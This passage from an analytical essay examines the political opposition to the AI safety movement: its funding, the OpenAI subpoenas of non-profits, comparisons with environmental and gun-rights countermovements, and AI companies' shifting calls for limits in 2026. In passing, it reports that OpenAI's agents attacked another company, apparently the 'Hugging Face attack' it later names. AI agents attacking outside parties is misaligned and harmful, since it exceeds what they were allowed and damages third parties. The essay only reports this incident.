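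Safety advocates make the same charge against their opponents, using the same type of evidence. Leading the Future is funded by people whose companies the rules would restrain, and a national law written to suit them would itself be regulatory capture. Sacks has had many personal investments in technology. Fei-Fei Li, one of the most respected critics of SB 1047, had a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Li's funding and Hendrycks's shares don't show that she was wrong about open models or that he was wrong about catastrophic risk.

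The accusations have had practical consequences. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, as part of its legal battle with Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. Encode said that he had not funded it, and that the demands went far beyond that question and covered its communications about SB 53. Brulle and Aronczyk describe how American opponents of environmental rules used lawsuits to burden activists with legal costs. The comparison may be unfair to OpenAI, which had a real dispute with Musk, but small non-profits have to pay a lawyer to respond to a subpoena whatever the motive behind it.

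### A movement or its investors?

Effective accelerationism came close to meeting Diani's definition of a movement, since it had informal ties, a shared identity and a cultural conflict with an opponent. It lacked the sustained public demands that Tilly's definition requires. Leading the Future makes many demands but has donors and consultants instead of members. Andreessen belongs to both, as a writer whom accelerationists admire and as a partner in a firm that pays for campaigns. Investors like him provide much of the connection between the two.

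The opposition is broader than a lobby because it includes free-market think tanks and programmers who believe that anyone should be able to download and change a model. Many in both groups opposed government control of technology long before anyone offered them money to write about AI, and they would probably continue without it. Both groups resemble the libertarian part of the climate opposition.

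Organised opposition to AI safety lacks a mass following. The Wise Use movement, which fought environmental limits on land use in the American West, had more than 1,500 groups in 1995, according to an estimate that Brulle and Aronczyk cite. Many of its supporters were ranchers and miners whose livelihoods were at stake. Nobody has organised anything similar for AI. Opponents could recruit people with something to lose, such as data centre builders or owners of small businesses that rely on chatbots, but so far they have mostly bought advertising. On this evidence, the opposition is a coalition of companies and investors with a sincere but small intellectual wing. A critic could say much the same of AI safety before ChatGPT, with foundations in place of companies.

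### The companies change position

Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions suggest that the autumn of 2026 should have been a very good time to recruit opponents. The AI safety movement had never looked more successful, its demands threatened more money than before, and the president was reluctant to accept new guardrails. Some resistance followed, and within days of the first calls for a slower pace, ABC News reported that the industry was divided. But some of the opposition's supporters also moved towards the safety movement's position. In November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superhuman AI, 15 months after Brockman had helped to start Leading the Future.

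He may see no contradiction, because a person can oppose 50 state laws and still want a national or international limit. The companies are also giving up very different amounts. Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January, which gives its competitors time to catch up. OpenAI's proposal concerns systems that don't exist yet. The September accord, which both companies signed with four others, does not commit anyone to slowing down.

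Self-interest can explain much of this even if nobody has changed their mind. If every company slows down at once, the leader keeps its lead for longer and its rivals lose their chance to overtake. Investors in those rivals therefore have good reason to call the new caution a cartel, and Andreessen's bootleggers seem more plausible in 2026 than they did in 2024. Anthropic's delay is the strongest evidence against this reading, because Anthropic acted alone. But a short delay does Anthropic fairly little harm, especially with Congress watching. If Anthropic extends it after January while its rivals carry on training, the self-interested explanation will look weak.

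Meyer and Staggenborg's theory explains the split poorly because it assumes that people already know they have the interest being threatened. OpenAI's leaders had thought that regulation was the threat, and then their own agents attacked another company. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises forecasts in which society drifts towards disaster without meaningful opposition, and argues that the expectation of superhuman AI could cause a social upheaval before any such system exists. The executives' proposals are a modest example of this, since they were reacting partly to an incident and partly to models that nobody had yet built.

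### A dispute that both sides use

The $125 million that investors raised for committees opposing the AI safety movement is good evidence that people with a lot at stake thought the movement could get laws passed. It is weaker evidence of the movement's strength, because the same committees also oppose rules on jobs, discrimination and chatbots for children, which have other, often more popular advocates.

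Opposition to AI safety may also outlast public alarm about AI. Laschever and Meyer (2021), in *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, compared American campaigns for gun control and gun rights from 1945 to 2015. The side with steadier revenue kept growing for longer, and the gun rights movement's money made it much less dependent on events that caught the public's attention. Leading the Future had its money before the Hugging Face attack and can wait for voters to forget the attack, while PauseAI was relying on donations that lasted a couple of months. The comparison fits the well-funded parts of AI safety less closely, because their donors' money comes from the same AI boom as their opponents' money.

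Each explanation for the growth of AI safety helps someone in this fight. The claim that donors built the movement gives officials a reason to ignore it. Leicht reported in 2025 that senior members of the administration were watching AI safety's funding and readily dismissing advice they could trace to its main donors. The claim that the movement grew because of its arguments lets supporters say that it is their opponents who are acting out of self-interest. The claim that progress in AI changed everybody's mind suits company heads best, because they can call for caution in 2026 without admitting that their critics were right in 2023.

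Participants' current accounts of the movement's origins are therefore poor evidence, and records from before the quarrel are more trustworthy. When Holden Karnofsky explained in 2012 why he would not recommend Yudkowsky's institute to donors, he had no movement to defend, and no super PAC was looking for proof that money came first.
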